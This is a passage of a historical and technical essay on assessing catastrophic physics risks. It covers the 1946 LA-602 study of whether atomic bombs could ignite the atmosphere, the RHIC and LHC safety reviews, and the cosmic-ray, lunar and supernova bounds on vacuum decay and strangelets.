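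In a June 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from artificial intelligence, compared Brookhaven's report with the 1946 Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere. *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a later discussion page, summarises the essay as saying that the Los Alamos report was a genuine discussion of the risk and the Brookhaven one "a work of public relations". Yudkowsky noted that the Los Alamos scientists wrote in secret for other scientists, went through the calculation before drawing a conclusion, and ended by admitting what they had not settled. The Brookhaven committee opened with a non-technical summary of its verdict and put the physics in appendices. He thought the Los Alamos scientists were trying to find something out, while everyone at Brookhaven knew beforehand what the report should conclude.

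Jaffe came close to agreeing. Yudkowsky quoted an interview that Jaffe gave in 2002 for *Perception of risk* (Shah, 2003), an MIT undergraduate thesis. Jaffe said that no scientist who understood the physics had thought RHIC posed the slightest threat, and that the committee was an attempt to take the public's fears seriously. He said that Wilczek had joined "to pay the wages of his sin".

The contrast is real but oversimplified. By August 1946, when the Los Alamos team finished its report, several atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, so the open question was whether much larger weapons could. The team was also less independent than any collider panel. Its members worked for the weapons programme, and one of them, Edward Teller, badly wanted to build a hydrogen bomb. Independence therefore can't explain their frankness, which most likely came from having no public to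 reassure. Yudkowsky concluded that an honest assessment of such a risk may have to stay secret for decades. But if Brookhaven had kept its report secret, Kent, Wagner, and Dar and his colleagues could not have found its flaws.

Critics most often quote a remark by Ellis, a member of the 2008 assessment group, from Cartlidge's 2010 Physics World article about Johnson's law-review article. Ellis thought the case against the LHC had long been closed. He said each new speculation was interesting, but the answer always came back to cosmic rays. Asked whether that made the safety reviews nothing more than a curiosity, he replied, "Correct," and went on, "There is no scientific motivation for these reviews. They are a foregone conclusion". In the same sentence, he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

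Johnson took this as apparent confirmation that CERN's researchers had worked towards a result they wanted. In context, Ellis more probably meant that existing evidence had already settled the matter, which is not an admission of bias. But it is an odd belief for a safety reviewer, because someone who thinks the answer is obvious has little reason to search hard for a flaw. The remark also undersells the work of Ellis's own group, whose argument was not obvious in advance. Giddings and Mangano found that the Earth's survival did not rule out every kind of dangerous black hole, and they had to look to dense stars for a better argument.

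### One team for safety, one for danger

Calogero proposed splitting the work between two groups of competent experts. A blue team would assess the risk as objectively as it could. A red team would make a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous, using only sound scientific arguments. If the red team described a way the experiment could cause a disaster, the blue team might answer that the scenario needed too many far-fetched assumptions, and the decision-makers would hear the whole exchange. He understood that nuclear power stations are assessed in a similar way, with the planners generally organising the blue team and the authority that licenses construction organising the red one.

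The main attraction of a red team is that it gives reviewers an incentive to find flaws in a laboratory's safety argument, because that is their job. Without that role, a physicist who criticizes the argument may irritate colleagues and look like a crank. Calogero also hoped that two teams would be less likely to overlook a danger altogether.

No collider review used the method. Calogero wrote in 2001 that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had really followed it, and he classed the RHIC papers as the work of blue teams. The 2003 group produced a single safety report, the 2008 group updated it, and the policy committee's panel assessed the update. Some authors came closest by taking both roles themselves. Dar and his colleagues invented a strangelet that would leave the Moon unharmed but still threaten the Earth, and Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that black holes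 never evaporate. But they were attacking weaker arguments in order to build stronger ones, and nobody had the job of attacking the final version. The replacement argument from Dar and his colleagues had its own loophole, which Kent and Wagner raised with the Brookhaven committee.

Posner took up the proposal in his book. Kapusta thought the Brookhaven committee was fair, but he could see the sense in letting each side choose the uncertain numbers that suited it best. Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who also worked on the LHC, disliked adversarial argument in court because it can give weight to claims that the science does not support. He told Cartlidge that he would hate to see a project's fate "rest on a silver tongue". His objection is weaker against two teams of physicists, who can expose each other's bad arguments, but it still applies because officials without the training to follow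 the physics might have to choose between the teams.

The red team's independence would also depend on who appointed it. A laboratory's director could easily pick a compliant one. The US Department of Energy could have appointed the team for RHIC, and CERN's Council the team for the LHC, but each body was paying for the machine under review. A permanent public body would be further removed from the project, though not necessarily more secure. Calogero recalled a French committee on major risks, created under President Mitterrand with the power to choose its own subjects and publish without permission. It examined a plan to run a high-speed railway line close to a nuclear power station, and soon afterwards a single line in a budget bill abolished it. No one gave a reason, but Calogero suspected that the railway was the cause.

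## Calculating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Nobody outside the American bomb project reviewed the claim that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the danger, helped calculate whether it was real, and signed the report that dismissed it. For decades, only people with a security clearance could read that report.

### Berkeley, July 1942

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley in July 1942 to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. According to the usual account, they settled that question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

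Teller worried that if a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air. Bethe told the story to the journalist John Horgan in 1991, and *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains the transcript. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found that two nitrogen nuclei were "incredibly unlikely" to react. He thought Teller accepted this very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he came back.

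Compton, the senior scientist who had to be reassured, was on holiday by a lake in Michigan when he heard the concern in person. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), he and Oppenheimer concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. Bethe believed that Compton kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculation or the better ones that followed.

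The historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe, who by 1991 had been answering questions about this for decades, played down how much concern remained in 1945 (quoted in Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). Some evidence from the time supports Wellerstein. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, watched the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, and wrote that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. That October, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the air, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test sound riskier.

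### What the documents say about the dates

Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan almost certainly took place in 1942, though popular accounts disagree about the date. Bethe remembered the trip as an interruption of the Berkeley discussions, which Oppenheimer summarised in a memorandum of 20 August 1942. Nautilus dates the trip to July 1943 and gives Los Alamos as its starting point.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. The government declassified it on 2 February 1973. Both dates come from *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a 1975 letter by Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke put the release in 1979, which cannot be correct, since Batzel's letter, written in December 1975, already listed the report as declassified.

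The scientists at Trinity had Bethe's 1942 work and later calculations by Konopinski and Teller, who apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. They could not have relied on LA-602, which dates from 1946. Its argument is probably close to the wartime one, but it is hard to be sure without the 1943 report.

### The energy balance

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, over a wide range of temperatures. Where they lacked data, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers".

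They took fusion between two nitrogen nuclei as the source of energy, because air is mostly nitrogen and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen. The most productive reaction they considered likely turns the pair into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They credited every reaction with that much. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so in their more pessimistic version they assumed that any two that touched would do so. The energy gained per nucleus per second is then

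gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The target area that one nucleus presents to another is σ, which they set at 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and v is the speed at which the two approach each other. The brackets mean an average over all pairs, and the factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice. In a milder version, they kept the full target area only for nuclei fast enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and reduced it steeply for slower ones.

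The hot region loses energy through radiation. Its nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape without reheating the region.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" defines a "safety factor" as the ratio of energy loss to energy gain. A reaction can sustain itself only if this factor drops below 1. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it falls as the air gets hotter because the gain rises more steeply than the loss. Just beyond 10 MeV, roughly 100 billion degrees, it is about 1.6. The paper describes this decline as the only disquieting feature of its results.

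A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if a bomb could heat the air to 10 MeV. Bethe estimated in 1946 that the air around an atomic bomb reached about one million degrees, which is about 100,000 times lower. The hot region would also have to be large. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a much smaller ball of hot air before they could keep it hot. To heat a ball with a radius of 57 metres to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would go into the air.

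They also considered what would happen if someone did build such an enormous bomb. In a fireball that size, X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and, on average, gain energy from each collision (a form of Compton scattering). A larger fireball therefore loses energy faster, and they calculated that this effect would quench any reaction within a few hundred metres.

They still had reservations. They thought some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation, they considered further work "highly desirable".

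In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles. According to Wellerstein, the group found some better ways to approach the problem and reached essentially the same conclusion. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less often than Teller and his co-authors had assumed in LA-602. The report's most important guess had therefore erred on the side of caution, as intended.

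### What secrecy did to the review

The public did not get LA-602, but in March 1946, five months before that report, Bethe (1946) published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists because people were worried about a planned series of naval tests. He noted that stars contain all the abundant elements of air and water at some 20 million degrees, far hotter than the surroundings of a bomb, and that these elements do not explode there. The cosmic-ray argument for collider safety uses the same kind of reasoning. Bethe said the weak point of his argument was that astronomers knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory, and he used it to support the nuclear calculations, not to replace them. He judged existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" but wanted a detailed study before any test of an improved one.

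Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, was not reassured by what he knew of the case and wrote to Bethe that month about the underwater test. He admitted knowing little nuclear physics, but he thought any argument for running even a slight risk of this kind looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His main fear was that the public would turn against science if scientists appeared careless. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

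Secrecy also limited what the researchers knew. Alexander Zucker, who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him or the other experimenters directly why the data mattered. They could still measure the reaction accurately, but they didn't know enough to ask whether someone had overlooked a different one.

In Germany, the question reached Hitler with little physics to support it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 whether a chain reaction would definitely stop, and did not get a clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star. Nautilus attributes Germany's lack of a serious bomb program to doubts that its physicists could build one in time, rather than to this fear.

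### "Three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. His account therefore included both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk he would accept. Three in a million is the best-known number in the story, but it varies in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

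The probability figure cannot have come from LA-602, which was written after the test and contains no probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that air at a certain temperature loses 1.6 units of energy for each unit it gains. To turn that into a chance of catastrophe, someone would have had to estimate how likely it was that the true rates differed enough to reverse the balance, or that some other kind of burning existed, and then how likely a bomb was to create the necessary conditions. The report contains none of these estimates. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, likewise found no result in the report from which anyone could derive a quantitative estimate.

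Bethe denied the figure for the rest of his life but gave different explanations for it. In a reply published in 1976, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, answering Kent through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Kent leans towards believing that Compton said it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck and would surely have objected to a false claim that he had risked humanity's survival. The Nautilus account casts more doubt on Buck, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Nobody has produced a calculation that yields the figure.

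The claim went largely unchallenged until November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in a Bulletin article called "The Ultimate Catastrophe". He wanted someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. An official in the US energy agency asked Livermore for comments, and Batzel replied before the end of the year.

Livermore's physicists had modelled a 375-megaton explosion in air. They assumed that nitrogen reacted five times as readily as it would if every contact between two nuclei caused a reaction, and the reactions still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. For the sea they assumed more than 100 times the actual amount of deuterium, and the reactions added 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton source. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". In 1979 two of the laboratory's physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published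 a calculation that igniting an ocean would take about twenty times as much deuterium as the real one contains and a bomb of some 20 million megatons.

Bethe's wording had also become firmer by then. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In his reply to Dudley, he wrote that there was "no chance whatever". Later physics justifies much of that change. Secrecy helped the figure in Buck's article keep circulating, because for fourteen years after the article appeared, the public could not read LA-602 and see that it contained no such figure.

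### Castle Bravo

The laboratory that produced LA-602 later made a serious mistake about a different nuclear reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb code-named Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. A picture caption in the Bulletin's reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb gives the expected yield as 6 megatons, and newspaper columnists quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* reported a range of 4 to 6 that April. The actual yield was nearly twice the highest of these estimates, and the explosion overwhelmed some of the instruments set up to measure it.

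The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers were counting on lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is another heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Although the designers were among the world's leading experts on such weapons, they left a reaction out of their model. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert, but the very fast neutrons in a hydrogen bomb also split lithium-7 and release tritium. This extra fuel made the explosion larger.

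LA-602 was better protected against this kind of mistake, though not fully. Bravo's designers wanted an accurate forecast, so missing a source of energy made their answer too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit, and they assumed that every pair of nitrogen nuclei that touched would react and release 17.7 MeV. That assumption covered most reactions between nitrogen nuclei that they might have missed. But they had to list reactions between other particles one at a time, so they could still have missed one of those. They checked protons, in case a bomb threw up clouds of steam over the ocean, and the particles that nitrogen fusion itself would release.

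Wiescher and Langanke point out that the original calculations left out one reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction releases far too little energy to ignite the atmosphere, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

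## Using natural collisions to limit the risk from vacuum decay and strangelets

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate only the reactions they had thought of, and the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked one. The cosmic-ray argument for collider safety avoids this problem because collisions in nature include every reaction such particles can undergo, known or unknown. To bound the risk this way, reviewers have to count those collisions and show they are similar enough to the collider's.

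### Matching a cosmic ray to a collider

The fastest cosmic rays carry far more energy than any particle in a collider, but most of it is wasted on impact. When a fast proton strikes one at rest, the debris has to keep moving forward to conserve momentum. Much of the energy goes into that motion, and only the remainder can make new particles. Two protons that meet head-on at equal speed have no net momentum, so all their energy is available. For a proton moving close to the speed of light that hits one at rest,

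available energy = √(2 × E × mc²)

Here E is the energy of the moving proton, and mc² is the energy contained in a proton's mass, about 0.94 billion electronvolts (GeV). The LHC's design energy is 14,000 GeV per collision. To match it, a cosmic-ray proton needs about 100 million GeV, some 15,000 times the energy of one proton in the LHC's beams.

Ellis and colleagues estimated how many such cosmic rays have hit the Earth. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them strike each square centimetre every second. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive each second, and more than 3 × 10²² have arrived in 4.5 billion years. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme on Earth about 150,000 times.

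Someone who has taken 300 safe lift rides can be 95% confident that the risk per ride is below 1 in 100, which is three divided by the number of rides. By the same rule, the Earth's survival of natural collisions equivalent to 150,000 LHC programmes puts the risk from one programme below about 1 in 50,000. Larger targets give tighter limits because they undergo more collisions. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that all the stars in the visible universe have together been through the equivalent of 10³¹ LHC programmes.

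This simple calculation treats every cosmic ray as a proton. If they were all iron nuclei, each would share its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, and the bound from the Earth would weaken to about 1 in 900. The Earth's survival is also problematic as evidence, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if the planet had been destroyed. The most troublesome difference is that debris from a collider can move much more slowly than debris from a cosmic-ray collision, which matters a great deal for strangelets but hardly at all for vacuum decay.

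### Vacuum decay

A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would spread at nearly the speed of light, regardless of how fast the debris that started it was moving. If one had started anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now, it would already have destroyed us. Physicists can therefore count collisions across the visible universe without working out what a bubble would do to a moon or a star.

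In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. They found that some 100,000 collisions with an available energy of at least 10¹¹ GeV, about seven million times that of the LHC, have occurred in our past light cone without causing vacuum decay. This is far fewer than the LHC's 10¹⁷ collisions, but natural collisions are far more common at lower energies.

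This result covered single particles and did not directly address heavy nuclei, which are much more complex. Hut extended the analysis to them in a talk at Brookhaven later that year. When Jaffe and colleagues updated it for RHIC, they estimated that about 10⁴⁷ pairs of iron nuclei had collided in our past light cone at RHIC's energy or above. They expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives an upper bound on the risk of about 2 in 10³⁶. Very heavy nuclei such as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are ten billion times rarer, and the bound weakens to 2 in 10²⁶. Nobody had measured how many such heavy nuclei there are at RHIC's energy, so Jaffe and colleagues had to extrapolate from lower energies. But even if their collision count was a billion times too high, the bound would still be 2 in 10¹⁷.

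Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that theory alone could not give an unequivocal bound on the risk of vacuum decay. According to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, our vacuum seems to be unstable in principle. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that triggering its decay would require about 1,000 Higgs bosons in the same place. Even ultra-high-energy collisions are about as unlikely to produce this as the vacuum is to decay on its own. Strumia also argued that natural collisions probably outnumber the usual estimates by tens of orders of magnitude, because those estimates count only collisions in open space, not those where cosmic rays are produced.

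### What a dangerous strangelet would need

A strangelet would destroy only what it touched. To limit the risk using natural collisions, physicists therefore need theory to predict where strangelets would end up and what they would do there.

The exclusion principle prevents two identical quarks from occupying the same state, so when many up and down quarks are packed together, some are forced into high-energy states. If some turn into strange quarks, they can occupy lower-energy states, but strange quarks are heavier, and the extra mass requires energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the energy saved might exceed the energy required, making this strange matter more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would still survive, because becoming strange matter would require many of their quarks to change at the same moment.

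For RHIC to destroy the Earth in this way, all of the following would have to be true:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk without enormous pressure to hold it together. Rough calculations make this unlikely but not impossible, and searches have found no sign of it.
- Small lumps of it last long enough to do damage. Surface effects make small lumps less stable than large ones, and theorists doubted that a strangelet lighter than about 10 to 30 protons and neutrons would hold together.
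- The stable form has a negative charge. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would be neutral, but strange quarks are heavier and so should be scarcer, which leaves a positive charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit in the surrounding material like an unusual atom. The forces that could make strange matter negative would also tend to break it apart.
- A collision between gold nuclei can make one. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while the collision is extremely hot, so physicists compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace.
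- The strangelet survives being brought to a stop and then keeps growing. It might break up, or reach a size at which its stable form is positive, but nobody could calculate whether it would. Jaffe and colleagues knew of "no absolute barrier" to rapid growth.

The committee estimated how likely the fourth condition was to be met. Experiments at lower energies suggested that each extra proton or neutron makes a clump about 50 times less likely to form, and the committee assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times less likely. Nearly every collision produces a deuterium nucleus, which has one proton and one neutron. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons would need the equivalent of 18 more than deuterium, along with 22 strange quarks. The probability of making one is therefore about 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or one in 10⁴⁶ collisions. Over ten years of running, RHIC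 would have about a 2 in 10³⁵ chance of making one. The committee considered this a generous overestimate because it assumed that every such clump would turn into strange matter.

Jaffe and colleagues argued that a disaster could happen only if several independent theoretical arguments were all wrong, but they probably overstated how independent the arguments are. The cases against the first three conditions all rely on similar rough models of quark matter, so one error might affect all three. The argument about strangelet production is more independent and has the best experimental support, although it assumes that strangelets form much as nuclei do.

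### The Moon

Cosmic rays rarely cause collisions between two heavy nuclei in the Earth's atmosphere, which is made of light nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its surface contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that over five billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei on the Moon with at least the energy of collisions at an older Brookhaven accelerator. If one of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be a ball of strange matter.

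The weak point is the need to come to rest. A strangelet moving through rock can be smashed by the nuclei it hits. For a negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons, the committee's formula gives

chance of surviving = e^(−350 × (γ − 1))

where γ is 1 for an object at rest and rises without limit as its speed approaches that of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, the strangelet has about a one-in-six chance of stopping intact. At a fifth it has less than one in a thousand, and at half the speed of light it has practically none.

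Whether the Moon's survival is evidence that a collider is safe depends on where in the collision strangelets form. Some debris moves along with the remains of each nucleus, and some is left in the middle, moving at the average velocity of the two. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the slow debris comes from the lunar nucleus, and any strangelet formed in the middle moves far too fast to survive. In a collider, the two nuclei arrive at equal speeds from opposite directions, so debris formed in the middle is almost at rest. If strangelets form only in the middle, RHIC could make slow ones even though cosmic rays hitting the Moon never do.

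The committee thought this very unlikely, because the middle of the collision contains fewer of the protons and neutrons needed to build a strangelet. It assumed instead that some strangelets would form near the remains of each nucleus, and it tried several assumptions about how many would move slowly enough to survive. Its revised report assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon was a millionth as likely to survive as one made at RHIC. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² collisions on the Moon, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ at RHIC, which gives an upper bound on the risk of 2 in 100 billion.

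That figure assumes that iron nuclei at a lower energy are a fair substitute for gold nuclei at RHIC's energy. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the bound is about 500,000 times weaker. If only gold and similarly heavy cosmic rays count, it is 100,000 times weaker. If both restrictions apply, there are only about as many effective collisions as RHIC would produce, and the bound becomes a probability of 1, so it rules nothing out.

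In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues published bounds ten times weaker, because they allowed for strangelets breaking up on the Moon but ignored that many would also break up at RHIC. They later corrected this, along with a sentence that had overstated the rate of lunar collisions about 300-fold, though the total used in the calculation had been right.

### Collisions in open space

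Dar and colleagues wanted a bound on the risk that would hold even if strangelets formed only in the middle of a collision. They had reason to take that case seriously, because an experiment at CERN had already fired lead nuclei at a fixed target and recorded as many collisions as RHIC would make in 100 years. After that, RHIC could be dangerous only if its higher energy or the slow debris from its head-on collisions made a difference.

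Cosmic rays that meet almost head-on in space with nearly equal energies act as a natural collider. A strangelet made in the middle of such a collision would move slowly. Thin interstellar gas would bring it to rest within about five million years, and it would later be swept into a newly forming star. It would then begin to consume the star, releasing about 100 times the energy that astronomers see in a supernova, the explosion of a dying star.

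The calculation starts with p, the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Over ten billion years, rare natural collisions in space would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. In a galaxy with 25 billion stars that is ten billion years old, strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues judged that astronomers would notice if strangelets raised that rate by half. This means p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet.

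A strangelet might also consume a star too slowly to cause an explosion. The affected stars would then shine more brightly over a long period. Dar and colleagues obtained the same bound by requiring that these stars not outshine all the normal stars in a galaxy. The bound was a hundred times weaker under the most pessimistic assumption about how much longer a star would last than the Earth.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives both groups' bounds for ten years of running and separately considers whether they are small enough. In the table, "gold" includes other very heavy nuclei, and "lower energy" means the energy of the older Brookhaven accelerator.

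| Evidence | Collisions assumed to resemble RHIC's | First bound | Revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Moon | Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moon | Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Moon | Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | None | None |
| Supernovae | Gold on gold, RHIC's energy, fast destruction | 2 in 100 million | Not revised |
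| Supernovae | Gold on gold, RHIC's energy, slow destruction | 2 in a million | Not revised |

Jaffe and colleagues thought that Dar and colleagues had been too cautious. They wrote that the bound from supernovae would be closer to 1 in 10²¹ if iron at lower energies was a fair substitute for gold. The bound therefore depends heavily on which collisions are judged similar. It also weakens as energy rises, because suitable cosmic rays become rarer. For the lead collisions planned at the LHC, the method of Dar and colleagues gives a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC, or a bound of roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years.

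### Kent's loopholes

Nobody appointed the red team that Calogero wanted, but Kent (2000) took on the role in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He looked for ways a dangerous strangelet could have escaped notice in nature, without claiming that any of them was likely.

Kent questioned whether iron behaves like gold, as the committee's lunar bounds assumed. He pointed out that if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would give no useful bound, even with the committee's own choice of strangelet speeds. The lunar bounds could therefore fail without the pattern of speeds that the committee had called "bizarre". He also thought that the committee might have chosen the wrong formula for the speeds, used too narrow a range of values in it, or misjudged how easily strangelets break up in rock.

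He found four gaps in the argument from supernovae:

- Strangelets might break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues assumed. They put the limit at a tenth of the speed of light, and the bound depends on the cube of that figure. If the true limit were a hundredth, the bound would be 1,000 times weaker, or 2 in 100,000.
- Strangelets might decay. One that lasted between about a millionth of a second and a million years could stop in the material around RHIC and start growing there, but one made in space would vanish before a star formed around it. This was the loophole that Kent and Wagner had raised with the Brookhaven committee.
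- Strangelets might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main element in space, and yet grow when they absorb the heavier nuclei found on Earth.
- A strangelet that absorbed hydrogen and threw off particles might recoil until it was moving fast enough to break up in its next collision.

Dar and colleagues had mentioned another loophole in the argument. If strange matter became unstable once its mass exceeded the Earth's, a strangelet could consume a planet but leave most of a star intact. They dismissed this possibility because it would require the constants of nature to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

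Some of these loopholes undermine only one of the two lines of evidence. A strangelet that decayed after a second would still have had time to destroy the Moon, and a strangelet formed only in the middle of a collision would still have ended up in stars. To escape both bounds, strangelets would need one property that undermines the lunar argument and another that undermines the stellar one. Jaffe and colleagues thought the required lifetime was near the upper limit of what theory allowed, and that strangelets that lasted that long would be even harder to make. But they conceded that no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" existed.

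They replied that finding a loophole in a bound does not make a strangelet more likely to form. That is correct, but it means the safety case for RHIC depended mainly on the theory of how strangelets form. The cosmic-ray argument had been attractive because it seemed to need little theory.

Kent also challenged the claim that positive strangelets are harmless. Inside the Sun, gravity would press nuclei against a positive strangelet hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and the strangelet might then grow. It would not reach the Sun on its own, but Kent noted that spacecraft travel towards the Sun and that someone might reuse parts of a particle detector in one. He considered the risk small. The Moon's survival is not evidence against this risk, because a positive strangelet would have left the Moon unharmed, but the argument from supernovae applies to both positive and negative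 strangelets.

### What RHIC's data added

RHIC ran for much longer than the ten years used in the reviews. Dunlop and Fischer describe a quarter-century of operation, though RHIC did not collide gold nuclei all that time. By 2004 it was also running at about five times the design collision intensity that Dar and colleagues had used. The bounds grow in proportion to the number of collisions, so the published bounds are probably lower than the same arguments would give for RHIC's full lifetime.

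Physicists on STAR, one of RHIC's experiments, looked for strangelets directly in 2004. A strangelet would have little charge for its mass, so the magnets beyond the detector would barely bend its path. It would strike an instrument 18 metres down the beam line and deposit a large amount of energy in a narrow spot, whereas a group of ordinary neutrons would spread out. *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider* (Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues) reports no strangelets in 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions. This result excludes the production of strangelets heavier than about 30 protons at rates above a few per million to a few per ten million such collisions, depending on their mass and charge.

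This search could not have established that RHIC was safe. Its limit still allows hundreds of strangelets or more in the number of collisions the reviewers expected. And the search looked for fast strangelets near the beam, while the most worrying kind would be almost at rest. In their revised report, Jaffe and colleagues had admitted the same weakness in earlier searches.

The measurements of ordinary particles were more useful, because they tested the theory of how strangelets would form. Ellis and colleagues reported that the proportions of different particles, including rare ones with three strange quarks, matched those expected from hot matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Strangelets should melt at that temperature. Before RHIC started, the main rival theory held that a hot plasma might cool slowly by shedding particles, leaving a lump rich in strange quarks. RHIC's plasma instead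 blew apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds, far too quickly to cool in this way.

The data were also relevant to two of Kent's objections to the lunar bounds. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, and the same furnace model described the results for copper and gold. The speeds of ordinary particles were spread at least as widely as the committee had assumed for strangelets. Both findings support the committee's assumptions, but only indirectly, because nobody has seen a strangelet whose speed could be measured. They don't rule out strangelets that decay in space or react differently with hydrogen.

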